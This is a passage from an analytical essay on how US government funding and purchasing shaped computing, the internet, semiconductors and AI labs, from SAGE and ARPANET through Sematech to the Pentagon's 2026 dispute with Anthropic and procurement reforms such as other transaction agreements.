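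The space race results are also hard to apply to frontier AI labs. NASA's contractors grew because its orders were large, while the labs' government contracts are small compared with their revenue. If defence research money has a big effect on AI, it is more likely to be among start-ups and university researchers who could not otherwise pay for their work.

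## Did paying for computing and the internet give the government lasting control?

The government paid for most early American computing and for the networks that became the internet. It had a good deal of control during development because it chose the projects, set the specifications and bought the machines. It kept much less once the technology had other users, and in several cases its own officials had planned to give up control.

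### SAGE

In the 1950s the government paid for roughly three quarters of American computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Air Force spent much of that money on SAGE, a computer system for detecting Soviet bombers. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that MIT began developing in 1944 to run flight simulators for the Navy. A simulator has to respond to the pilot at once, so Whirlwind needed to calculate faster than any existing machine, and its costs kept rising. By 1949 it took nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's funding by more than three quarters in 1951, but the Air Force provided money because a computer that fast could also track incoming aircraft.

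Each of SAGE's 23 control centres had two IBM computers, one running and one in reserve. They combined reports from more than a hundred sources, mostly radars, and showed the aircraft on screens. The system cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. By the time the last centre opened in 1963, long-range missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. SAGE centres still stayed in service until the mid-1980s.

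The Air Force controlled the SAGE centres, but the knowledge gained from building them spread. IBM earned more than $500 million by building 56 computers for SAGE, and it used what it learned to develop SABRE, the airline reservation system it sold from 1964. Kenneth Olsen, a Whirlwind engineer, founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and said the company was based entirely on Whirlwind technology. The non-profit organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. Its policy was not to oppose recruiters or match their offers.

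MIT benefited more from the patents than the military did. Whirlwind's engineers invented magnetic core memory, which replaced every other kind of computer memory within about five years. MIT licensed it widely and collected $25 million in royalties on sales to non-government customers. The Navy and the Air Force together spent about $17.4 million on Whirlwind. The case does not fit Bailey's account, in which, until 1980, the government took nearly all the rights to inventions it funded.

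### Licklider's office and Engelbart's laboratory

ARPA set up a computing office in 1962, partly because President Kennedy had asked for better systems for commanding American forces. Its first head was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively, as partners in solving problems. He and his successors gave long contracts to research groups at a few universities. A programme manager with an idea had to persuade only two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA.

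One of Licklider's first big grants went to MIT for Project MAC, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The office justified the project to the military as research on command and control, but Licklider wanted to change how people thought about computing. The project worked on time-sharing, in which a computer switches between its users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves. Time-sharing also made financial sense, because the power of a large computer rose roughly with the square of its price. Two departments with $1 million each could pool their money, buy a machine four times as powerful as either could afford alone, and each get twice as much computing.

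With a budget of $15 million in 1965, ARPA's computing office could steer computer science more than any other part of the government, but its way of working made it hard for the government to keep control of the results. ARPA held conferences to introduce researchers to companies because the Pentagon expected to benefit from a larger commercial industry. By 1967 twenty companies were competing to sell time-sharing services to businesses, as ARPA had wanted. Many of the graduate students it funded also had to look for careers outside the few universities it favoured, and they took their methods with them.

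ARPA and NASA funded Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, the research institute that Stanford then owned. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the laboratory's system, NLS, at a computer conference in San Francisco. A user could click on a highlighted word with a mouse to jump to another part of the document or to a different one. NLS was never a commercial success, but it inspired researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, who were developing personal computers. Neither ARPA nor NASA had any obvious control over what Xerox did with the idea.

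### Why ARPA built the ARPANET

Robert Taylor took over ARPA's computing office in 1966 and worried that the agency was paying for similar expensive computers at site after site. He proposed a network that would let researchers at one site use a computer at another, and he recruited Lawrence Roberts from MIT to oversee it.

The network used packet switching, which cuts a message into small packets, each carrying its destination address. Computers at the junctions forward each packet separately and can reroute it if a link fails or gets too busy. A telephone call, by contrast, holds a line open throughout, which wastes capacity when computers communicate in short bursts. According to Taylor, some engineers at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, said in 1967 that packet switching wouldn't work. IBM chose not to bid for the contract to build the network, which ARPA gave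 to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts firm. The firm installed the first node at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. A month later, a computer there sent the first message to another computer, at SRI.

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, at the Air Force's think tank RAND, designed a military communications network that would keep working after a nuclear attack because it had many links and no central control. Many people confuse this project with the ARPANET, and so believe that the Pentagon built the ARPANET to survive a nuclear attack. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1999) report in *A Brief History of the Internet* that groups at MIT, RAND and a British government laboratory worked on packet networks in parallel without knowing about one another. Roberts already had a plan for the ARPANET when he heard about Baran's work, at the 1967 conference where he presented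 that plan.

Leiner and his eight co-authors helped build the network, and a footnote in the Internet Society's 1997 edition of their history says the story that it was built to survive a nuclear war is a "false rumor" that started with the RAND study. They are describing their own motives, but the National Research Council also traces the myth to Baran's research and says ARPA's purpose was to share computers. The first four sites, three universities and SRI, fit that purpose because they all did computer research and would have been of little use in commanding a nuclear war.

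Even so, the ARPANET came from a military agency, and the office behind it existed partly to improve command systems. ARPA's later work on linking different kinds of networks did aim to keep them running after large parts were lost. One of those networks used radio, so it needed a way to keep messages intact when an enemy jammed the signal.

### How control lapsed

ARPA began to lose control of the network's protocols, the rules for how computers exchange data, almost as soon as there were any. From 1969 the researchers circulated their proposals in informal notes called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and answer. In 1973 Robert Kahn at ARPA and Vinton Cerf at Stanford worked out TCP/IP, the protocols that the internet still uses. TCP/IP lets networks of different designs exchange packets, so a new network could join without rebuilding its own system. ARPA paid three groups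 to write working versions, and paid researchers at Berkeley to include TCP/IP in their version of the Unix operating system, which much of the computer science community used.

Once the specifications were public, a company could build compatible equipment without a contract from ARPA. By the early 1980s dozens of companies were doing so, partly because the Pentagon required TCP/IP in many of its purchases. IBM and other computer makers preferred to sell networks that used their own proprietary protocols, and by the late 1980s IBM's networks were bringing in several billion dollars a year. The National Research Council sees the internet's success as a victory for an open system over these proprietary ones. If that is right, the government could hardly have kept tight control of the protocols and still seen them adopted so widely.

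On 1 January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to TCP/IP. The common protocols let the Pentagon split the network in two, moving its operational traffic to a network called MILNET and leaving the ARPANET to researchers. The Pentagon therefore kept control of the part it needed for military operations and had less reason to restrict the rest.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) took the lead in the mid-1980s. Only ARPA's contractors could use the ARPANET, but NSF wanted to connect scholars in every discipline. In 1985 it chose TCP/IP for its own network, NSFNET. A university that took NSF's money for a connection had to make that connection available to all qualified users on campus. Each campus joined a regional network, and the regional networks connected to a national backbone that NSF paid for.

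NSF planned from early on for private companies to take over. It encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers, which would spread their costs, but it allowed only traffic that supported research or education on its national backbone. A business could therefore use the internet within its own region but needed a private carrier to send commercial traffic across the country. According to the Internet Society, NSF intended this rule to stimulate private long-distance networks, and several soon appeared. In 1991 the consortium upgrading NSF's backbone, whose members included IBM and the telephone company MCI, added a privately owned backbone for commercial services.

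The Pentagon had shut down the ARPANET by 1990. In April 1995 NSF stopped funding the NSFNET backbone and gave the money to the regional networks so they could buy long-distance service from private carriers. The last restrictions on commercial use ended the same month. NSFNET had cost the government $200 million since 1986. NSF correctly says that the rapid growth of commercial services prompted it to close the backbone, but its own rules had encouraged that growth.

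The government kept control over internet names and numbers for much longer. It had paid for the work of assigning them since the ARPANET's early days, and until October 2016 the Commerce Department had to approve changes to the top level of the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as a university's web address into a number. This control lasted because the whole internet relied on one central list, which networks could not bypass the way they could route packets around a broken link, and because the government kept renewing the contract to manage it.

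### The hobbyists

The owner of a time-shared computer decides who may use it. Personal computers removed that power, as some of their developers intended. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* describes the Homebrew Computer Club, which began meeting in Silicon Valley in 1975 to experiment with small computers. Its members included Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, and Lee Felsenstein, an engineer who opposed the Vietnam War.

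Fang draws on the media historian Fred Turner, who writes that activists in the 1960s feared the military's systems of command and control would eventually be used to control Americans. Some of them responded by using technologies with military origins for their own purposes. They thought a personal computer could encourage creativity and independence. They also imagined computer networks as self-governing communities, although the Pentagon had paid for the main network.

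Some hobbyists had political aims, but they could act on them only because the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip, had become cheap enough to buy. By the 1970s chipmakers sold mostly to civilians, and a hobbyist who bought a chip had no contract with the Pentagon and no reason to seek its approval.

DARPA later helped connect personal computers to the internet. It paid for David Clark's group at MIT to write a compact version of TCP/IP, first for an experimental Xerox computer and then for the IBM PC, when many people believed the protocols were too large and complicated for such small machines. The number of computers on the internet grew sharply in the 1980s as offices and universities connected their PCs, which made the network more useful and harder for any one agency to run.

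### The rights that public funding leaves

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives the US government some permanent rights in inventions it pays for. Universities, other non-profit organisations and small companies can own the inventions they make with federal research money, but the government gets a licence to use each invention without paying royalties, and it can have a contractor use it on its behalf. The owner can still sell licences to private companies, including an exclusive one to a single company.

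The act also gives the agency that paid for the research "march-in" rights to make the owner license the invention to someone else. The agency can do this if the owner is not taking reasonable steps to put the invention to practical use, is not meeting public health or safety needs, or breaks certain rules about public use or manufacturing in the United States. In the law's first forty years, agencies received several petitions to march in, mostly over drug prices, and rejected them all.

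March-in rights would give the government only narrow control even if agencies used them often. An agency can use them to bring in a second supplier, but not to decide what the first supplier does with the invention. The rights apply only to inventions conceived, or first made to work, under the government's funding agreement. Rights in software and data depend on other terms in the contract.

### The grants behind Google

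Google's search engine is a good example of what these rights are worth. In 1994 NSF led the Digital Library Initiative, which made six awards, including one to Stanford. According to NSF's *On the Origins of Google* (2004), none of the early proposals explicitly included research on the web. Larry Page, a graduate student on the Stanford project, became interested in it anyway. He realised that a link to a web page was evidence that somebody thought the page worth visiting. His method, PageRank, ranks a page by how many other pages link to it, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

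Sergey Brin, another student on the project, joined Page, and they built a prototype search engine and tested the method on 24 million pages. The project and some companies paid for the equipment. In 1998 Page and Brin raised private money, moved the machines to a friend's garage and incorporated Google.

NSF, NASA and DARPA supported the initiative, according to the Center for American Progress. The initiative paid Page as a graduate researcher, while Brin had a separate NSF fellowship. Page's patent on PageRank, *Method for node ranking in a linked database*, filed in January 1998, cites only an NSF grant. Some Pentagon money therefore supported the research behind Google, through DARPA's share of the programme. But the Pentagon did not create Google, since a civilian agency led the programme and private investors paid to start the company.

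Page's patent on PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, states that the government has "certain rights in the invention". The patent record includes a licence from Stanford that let NSF use the method, but this was worth little to the agency because its staff could use Google's website for free. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to Google in exchange for shares, which it later sold for about $336 million.

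The licence gave the government no influence over Google's search results and no share of its profits. March-in rights would not have helped either, because Google was clearly putting the invention to practical use. The patent has expired, so anyone can use the method. Bargains like this lead Mazzucato to call for a public return on research. Stanford's shares show that such a return was possible, at least for an owner that could negotiate its own terms.

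### Public money for AI

AI began as a field with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500 to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that brought together many of the field's founders, and companies such as IBM paid their own researchers. But the Air Force was already involved through RAND, where it paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program.

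IBM soon lost interest in AI, and around 1960 an internal report argued against supporting it broadly. ARPA's computing office then turned a few small projects into a large field. About a third of Project MAC's annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives. According to the National Research Council, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, especially at MIT, Stanford, SRI and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

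In the 1970s DARPA began demanding quicker results. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, blames the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a military purpose, and the Nixon administration's preference for practical applications. It also reports that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, pressed researchers hard for work that looked useful in the short term. Heilmeier probably mattered more to AI than the amendment did, since the agency had disqualified none of its projects under the amendment. Researchers at SRI had made lasting advances in planning and machine vision while building a robot called Shakey, but they faced heavy criticism once DARPA expected something different. DARPA's control over future grants did not let it take back what researchers had already learned.

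Public money remained important for decades. The National Research Council reported in 1999 that the federal government had supplied roughly 70 per cent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. Some government-funded research reached consumers. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, began as a spin-off from a DARPA project called CALO, according to DatacenterDynamics.

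Deep learning changed who paid for AI research. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Canadian public money had supported Hinton for years. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S* (2018) reported that some experts feared the field would lose the long-term focus of government programmes as companies set their own direction.

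### Models trained with private money

The frontier labs benefit from this research, but mostly through published results that anyone can use. They trained their models mainly with private money, so the government has no funder's rights in them. It has no royalty-free licence to Claude or ChatGPT under the Bayh-Dole Act, and it can't use march-in rights to make Anthropic or OpenAI license a model to a competitor. Buying access to a model doesn't give the government these rights, because the lab developed the model at its own expense. If the Pentagon pays a lab to develop something new, the agreement may give the government rights in that work.

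AI Now argues that AI can't be separated from the chip industry, which the government has supported since the early Cold War. But that support doesn't give officials a contract or law they can enforce against an AI lab.

Funder's rights might be less useful for AI than they sound. A patent licence lets the government use a method, but it would not give the government a trained model, the data centre that runs it or the engineers who know how to improve it. Similarly, NSF's licence for PageRank did not include Google's web index or computers.

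The government tried a different approach in August 2025, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for the shares with grants it had already awarded Intel for factories and secure military chips but had not yet paid out. Shares don't expire as patents do, and they gain value from everything a company sells, including products the government never funded. In that respect they are closer to what Mazzucato wants than anything in the Bayh-Dole Act.

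The government's shares in Intel gave it little formal control, however. It took no seat on the board, agreed to vote with the board on most matters, and gave up its right to a share of profits under an earlier grant. Its only real leverage was an option to buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply if Intel stopped owning most of its chip manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from selling its factories. The government may have more influence in practice, since Intel depends on it for export licences and contracts. But the government now profits when Intel sells more chips, which could make it less impartial in deciding where Intel may sell them.

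An AI lab would have less reason than Intel to accept such a deal. Intel was losing money and needed the grants to build its factories. The frontier labs don't need public money in that way, so the government would have to offer something else, such as help with electricity or land for data centres.

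## Which side has depended more on the other?

The government has few rights in the AI models that labs trained with private money, but it can still have power over the labs as a customer. It has more power if a lab gets much of its revenue from the government, and less if the lab would be hard to replace. The balance can change within a few years, as it did with the integrated circuit.

### Chips in the 1960s

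In 1962 the US government bought every chip that American companies shipped. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper for the think tank RAND, reproduces yearly figures for the period compiled by the economist John Tilton.

| Year | Sold to the government ($ million) | Sold to everyone else ($ million) | Government share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94 |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85 |
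| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72 |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53 |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43 |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37 |

The government bought more chips every year, but civilian purchases grew much faster, from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. In 1964 Robert Noyce of Fairchild thought military and space customers might still be taking 55 per cent of chips in 1970, but the government's share was already below that in 1966.

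Tilton had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years, and other sources give different figures. The series in Mowery (2011), *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, also starts at 100 per cent but gives a share of 55 per cent for 1965. Citing Tilton, Bown and Wang (2024) say that military and space programmes took about half of American chip production in the early 1960s. His yearly figures for that period are much higher, but the share for 1962 to 1968 as a whole is about half ($402 million out of $828 million).

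Early chips depended more on government purchases than the companies that made them did. In 1962 chips made up less than 1 per cent of the American semiconductor industry's $575 million in shipments. Most of the rest were separate components such as transistors. The government bought 39 per cent of all semiconductors that year, down from a peak of 48 per cent in 1960. If the government had lost interest in chips, Texas Instruments and Fairchild would have lost a promising new product but kept most of their sales.

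### How Minuteman and Apollo paid for learning

Early chips had few buyers outside the government. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using chips in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. By 1965 Minuteman II was the largest single consumer of chips, according to JEDEC, the industry's standards body.

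Large orders mattered because manufacturers learned by making chips. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. If r is that percentage, written as a fraction, the cost after n doublings is:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Ten doublings multiply total output by about a thousand. A device that cost $100 at the start would then cost about $11 if r is 0.2, or about $3 if r is 0.3.

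The formula also explains why the first customers matter so much. An order for 1,000 chips doubles the total output of an industry that has made only 1,000, but manufacturers learn almost nothing from the same order once they have made a million. NASA and the Air Force bought chips when they cost the most and manufacturers learned the most from each order, while civilian customers could wait for the price to fall.

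The government also paid companies before they delivered anything, while work was in progress, and military users told them a great deal about how the devices performed. The government had long paid high prices too, roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers paid in the mid to late 1950s. Not all of that difference was a subsidy, since the military demanded devices that worked in extreme heat and rarely failed.

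Some civilian demand appeared early. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reports that a new company, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, while IBM waited until 1969. But by 1964 government orders had already driven chip prices down steeply. The industry might have reached civilian customers without Apollo and Minuteman, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for its early progress.

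The military's second-source rule kept the government from depending on any one chip company. A supplier had to find another American company that could make an identical part, and the two exchanged designs and enough manufacturing know-how to do so. In the early 1960s, chipmakers relied on the government as the main customer for their new product, but the government could buy from several of them.

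### A smaller customer with fewer choices

By the 1970s the government was buying only about a tenth of the industry's semiconductors. Its share fell to 6 per cent in 1973, when total shipments rose by about 80 per cent, and was back at 12 per cent in 1977. Some companies depended on the government far more than others. According to Heinrich, military and aerospace contractors accounted for 9 per cent of Fairchild's integrated circuit sales in 1978 and 11 per cent of Texas Instruments', but 30 per cent of AMD's. Performance Semiconductor, a Sunnyvale start-up that later earned 60 per cent of its revenue from military sales, folded in the early 1990s when defence budgets shrank.

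Most chip companies no longer found military customers worth the trouble. These customers wanted chips that could withstand unusual heat and radiation, and they wanted to keep buying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, usually much longer than a commercial product lasted. The best new chips were now civilian. Intel released its 8086 microprocessor commercially in 1978 and the military version two years later, when it was already shipping the next model to civilians. The Navy's Aegis radar and the Pershing II missile's guidance system both used a radiation-hardened version of an earlier Intel processor, which Intel had licensed royalty-free to a government weapons laboratory.

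Around 1980 the Pentagon tried to regain its influence by starting a programme for very fast military chips, with a budget of about $200 million. The programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery says it failed to meet its objectives, and he takes this as evidence that the government had little influence in a mainly commercial market. Slomovic wrote in 1988 that only one weapons system, the F-111D jet, was getting the new chips. Intel, which had refused to take part from the beginning, was about to launch a processor with more than a million transistors.

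Under the second-source rule, the Pentagon could still get a spare supplier for a particular part, but it could not make companies design the parts it wanted. It accounted for a tenth of the market, so it had to adapt civilian chips or pay a great deal for its own.

### Sematech

In the 1980s the chip companies needed the government again, though not mainly as a customer. American firms made 90 per cent of the world's dynamic memory chips in 1975. Japanese competitors then offered better quality at lower prices, and by 1986 the American share of the standard memory chip market had fallen to 5 per cent. All but two of the large American producers had stopped making them. The Pentagon worried that American weapons would come to rely on Japanese suppliers.

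A Pentagon advisory board argued that defence orders alone could no longer sustain a chip industry, so the country's defence depended on a healthy civilian one. That argument helped to justify Sematech, a research consortium that fourteen American companies formed in 1987. Its members had more than 80 per cent of the country's chip manufacturing capacity. The government contributed $100 million a year, about half of the budget by Mowery's account, though Slomovic, writing when Sematech was new, expected the companies to put in $150 million. Noyce, who had kept Fairchild's research largely free of military money, became Sematech's chief executive.

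From the start, people in the industry feared that the government would try to direct the research because it was paying so much of the cost, while government officials feared that the results would not meet military specifications. Sematech's original plan was for members to share sensitive manufacturing know-how, but they competed with one another and refused. It turned instead to helping chipmakers work with the companies that built their machines. Some important American equipment makers still went out of business, and members did not always buy the machines they had helped to develop. Three members left in 1991 and 1992.

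American chipmakers and equipment companies had begun to regain market share by the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much credit Sematech deserves. Mowery points out that Japanese manufacturers were in decline by then and that new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were buying American equipment. Heinrich attributes Silicon Valley's recovery mostly to new products such as custom chips. The best evidence in Sematech's favour is that its members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in the 1990s. That suggests they found its research useful, but it doesn't show that Sematech rescued the industry.

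The money was small compared with the companies' sales. Even in 1977, a decade earlier, $100 million a year would have been only about 2 per cent of the industry's shipments. But the companies had also lobbied for protection from Japanese competition, and Congress passed trade legislation to help them, which no customer could have done.

### The 2020 contract data

Around 2018, when Google dropped its Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, politicians and executives began to complain that Silicon Valley had abandoned the military. Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, tested this complaint against public records of federal contracts from 2016 to mid-2020. Poulson works at Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that investigates the technology industry. He ranked well-known technology companies by the value of their contracts with each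 of 26 military, law enforcement and other agencies.

Hewlett-Packard and its spin-offs ranked in the top ten at eight of the agencies. IBM, Microsoft, Dell and several telephone companies also ranked far above Palantir and Anduril, which were much better known for military work. Of the famous technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter appeared to stay out of major military and police contracts.

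Much of the work was hard to see because it passed through other companies. Poulson searched the records for product names, checked thousands of awards by hand, and kept 6,860 connected with Microsoft, 477 with Amazon and 384 with Google. Almost all of Amazon's cloud computing work for the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security went through little-known contractors. One of these, ECS Federal, was also the main contractor for Google's drone work. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* notes that this arrangement makes a company's commercial and military business seem more separate than they are.

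The rankings are good evidence that large technology companies did more defence work than their image suggested, but weak evidence that they depended on it. Poulson ranked each company by the money the government had committed, by the current value of its contracts and by their maximum value, then used the highest of the three ranks. Microsoft came second at the Pentagon's information systems agency entirely because of a cloud contract called JEDI. The contract could have been worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon had guaranteed only $1 million and cancelled it in 2021. Even the maximum would have averaged $1 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's annual revenue of about $143 billion at the time.

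### What the labs earn from the government

A frontier AI lab's share of revenue from the Pentagon looks more like Microsoft's than a 1960s chipmaker's. The Pentagon's 2025 award to Anthropic was capped at $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. Reports in February 2026 put Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a whole year) at roughly $14 billion. The award was therefore worth at most about 0.7 per cent of annualised revenue.

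This figure leaves out some government business. The military also used Claude through Palantir's software, and Anthropic's earnings from that use would not appear in its own Pentagon contract, just as most of Amazon's government cloud work did not appear under Amazon's name. Civilian agencies bought AI services too. But Anthropic would have needed $1.4 billion a year from the government to match the share that the chip industry earned from it in the 1970s, about 10 per cent. That is fourteen times the most it could have averaged per year from the Pentagon award.

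Losing the contract would therefore have done little direct damage to Anthropic's finances, unlike the cut in military orders that hurt Varian in the 1960s.

### How hard Claude was to replace

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified systems. After American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagined the software failing or refusing a request during the next operation, and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had no alternative.

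At the end of February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Ma reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly. The government had just declared Anthropic a security risk, so its continued use of Claude in the war suggests that it could not easily switch.

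Michael had a reason to stress the danger of relying on Anthropic, since he was defending the decision to break with the company. But his account also made the Pentagon look careless. The six-month deadline supports his account, as do later reports, cited by Toh and Mullins, that the military struggled to remove Claude from critical systems.

It was easier for the Pentagon to find another company than to replace Claude in systems that people already used. OpenAI soon agreed to a deal for classified work, as did xAI, and the Pentagon was trying to bring in Google. Michael said he wanted all of them on exactly the same terms because "I need redundancy". But he described Anthropic as "deeply embedded" in the department, because it had pursued large organisations more aggressively than its rivals and sent engineers to work alongside them.

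The Pentagon's search for several AI suppliers resembles its old second-source rule for chips, but an AI model is harder to duplicate. A second company could make a chip that fitted the same socket and worked the same way. Two language models can give different answers to the same question, so the military has to test a new one and adjust the software around it before relying on it in combat. To keep a second model ready, the military also has to pay for and test both.

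Any one lab would still be less able to insist on its own terms if the Pentagon had several suppliers. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil about six months after Trump's order, but the Pentagon uses that platform mainly for office work, so their addition doesn't show that it had found a replacement for Claude in choosing targets.

In early 2026, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than Anthropic depended on the Pentagon's money. Anthropic's product was already built into the Pentagon's systems, but the Pentagon could reduce this dependence with time and effort. Chipmakers in 1962 could do much less about having only one customer, because most civilians did not yet want their chips.

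### Power that does not come from buying

Anthropic's small share of revenue from the Pentagon understates how much the government could hurt it. When Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a decision it has fought in court, he also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Those contractors' spending on Claude does not count as government revenue. If their military work had brought in, say, 5 per cent of Anthropic's sales, losing it would have cost the company $700 million a year, whereas the Pentagon award could have averaged at most $100 million a year. A contractor might also drop Claude altogether rather than run one AI system for military work and another for everything else.

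The government had this kind of power over the electronics industry even before it was a major customer. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 for telephone networks, and AT&T was large enough to pay for the research itself. But the laboratory feared that the military would classify the invention, so it told the armed services only a week before the public announcement. They did not classify it. The Justice Department had more effect, through an antitrust case rather than purchases. It sued AT&T in 1949, and under the 1956 settlement AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone for very little money, which helped new companies such as Fairchild enter the business.

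AI labs are exposed to similar decisions. They need permits and electricity for data centres, although state and local authorities make many of those decisions. Export rules could also restrict their access to foreign customers. A ban on selling abroad would cut Anthropic off from all its foreign customers, whereas losing the Pentagon award would have cost it less than 1 per cent of its revenue.

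When the government uses such powers, it can disrupt its own work too. Barring Anthropic from defence work meant the military had to replace a model it was using in a war, which is presumably why the order allowed six months. A similar threat will be easier for the Pentagon to carry out once it has another model working in the same systems.

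## How rules for buying commercial technology led to the AI labs' defence contracts

The Pentagon came to rely on Claude under limits on its use that Anthropic had written. There is no sign that Watkins-Johnson ever tried to restrict how the Navy used a jammer. The difference may be partly due to changes since the early 1990s in how the Pentagon buys technology, which let software companies sell to it on terms closer to those they offer other customers. If these changes brought the AI labs into defence work, the history helped to shape the labs' ties with the Pentagon today. But the labs might have taken on that work anyway, in which case the early history of chips and radar tubes is mostly a similar case and not a cause of those ties.

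### The 1993 dinner and the turn to commercial products

After a dinner at the Pentagon in the autumn of 1993, William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen defence executives that military spending would fall to a new low and stay there. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, mergers over about two decades reduced more than 75 defence firms to five giants, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money each year.

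The dinner helps explain why the Pentagon later had so few big weapons makers to choose from and went looking for new suppliers. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, says it also began a "Great Schism" between commercial technology and defence. But the split in chips came much earlier, since the government was already a minor customer by the 1970s. In computers there was hardly a split, since Poulson found Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft still selling heavily to the military in the late 2010s.

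William Perry became defense secretary in 1994 and that June told the armed services to use commercial standards wherever they could. They now needed special permission to require a military specification. Electronics companies therefore had less reason to keep separate production lines for the Pentagon, and officials found it easier to buy existing software than to commission new software.

Congress went further the same year with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which requires agencies to look for a suitable commercial product before paying to have one developed. The act and the regulations that followed excused sellers of commercial products from much of the cost reporting that other contractors faced. Under those regulations, agencies normally buy commercial software under the seller's public licence, if it is consistent with federal law and meets their needs. A software company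 could therefore sell to the government and keep its code, its prices and its usual conditions of use.

The Pentagon did not always follow the 1994 act. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, which was planning to commission a new intelligence system without properly considering the one Palantir already sold. Palantir won, and later got a contract. Its executives have said that the act may be "the most violated law on the books". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but even one of the best-known software companies had to sue to make the Army follow the act, 22 years after it passed.

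### In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit

In 1999 the CIA backed a new non-profit fund, In-Q-Tel, to invest in start-ups whose products the intelligence agencies might use. A start-up could take its money without first learning to be a government contractor, and could keep selling to civilians. Palantir received about $2 million from In-Q-Tel in an early funding round and was working for national security agencies by 2008. Its co-founder Peter Thiel was already rich from PayPal, so In-Q-Tel probably helped the company more with introductions to intelligence analysts than with money.

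In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google's headquarters. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced it in a speech at Stanford. The office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, was supposed to sign contracts in months rather than years. Lauren Dailey, one of its first procurement specialists, later said that the Pentagon was not "even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley and would have to change how it did business. The Pentagon had been similarly weak as a buyer in the chip market around 1980 and had responded by paying for chips of its own, but this time it changed its contracts.

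### How other transaction agreements work

Dailey's solution was the other transaction agreement, a contract form that is exempt from most procurement rules. NASA first used it in the 1950s. In an ordinary federal contract, regulations supply many of the terms, and the government can change the work or cancel it for its own convenience. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the contractor usually has to keep working until a dispute is settled. In an other transaction agreement, the parties can negotiate all of these terms, including who owns the results and who may end the deal.

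The form is mainly for companies new to defence. The Pentagon can generally use it for a prototype if a non-traditional contractor does a significant part of the work, or if the company shares the cost. Roughly, a firm is non-traditional if it has not worked in the past year on a contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. NCMA's *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts* describes a survey of 111 AI firms, of which 77 were non-traditional.

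The Defense Innovation Unit combined these agreements with a quick way of choosing companies. It describes a problem, and companies reply with a short paper, slides or a video demonstration. The unit can pick several of them, negotiate with each and pay for prototypes. Even after a successful prototype, a company used to have to compete for a production contract, and a start-up could run out of money in the meantime. Dailey noticed that a passage of fewer than 150 words in the defence authorisation act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without another competition.

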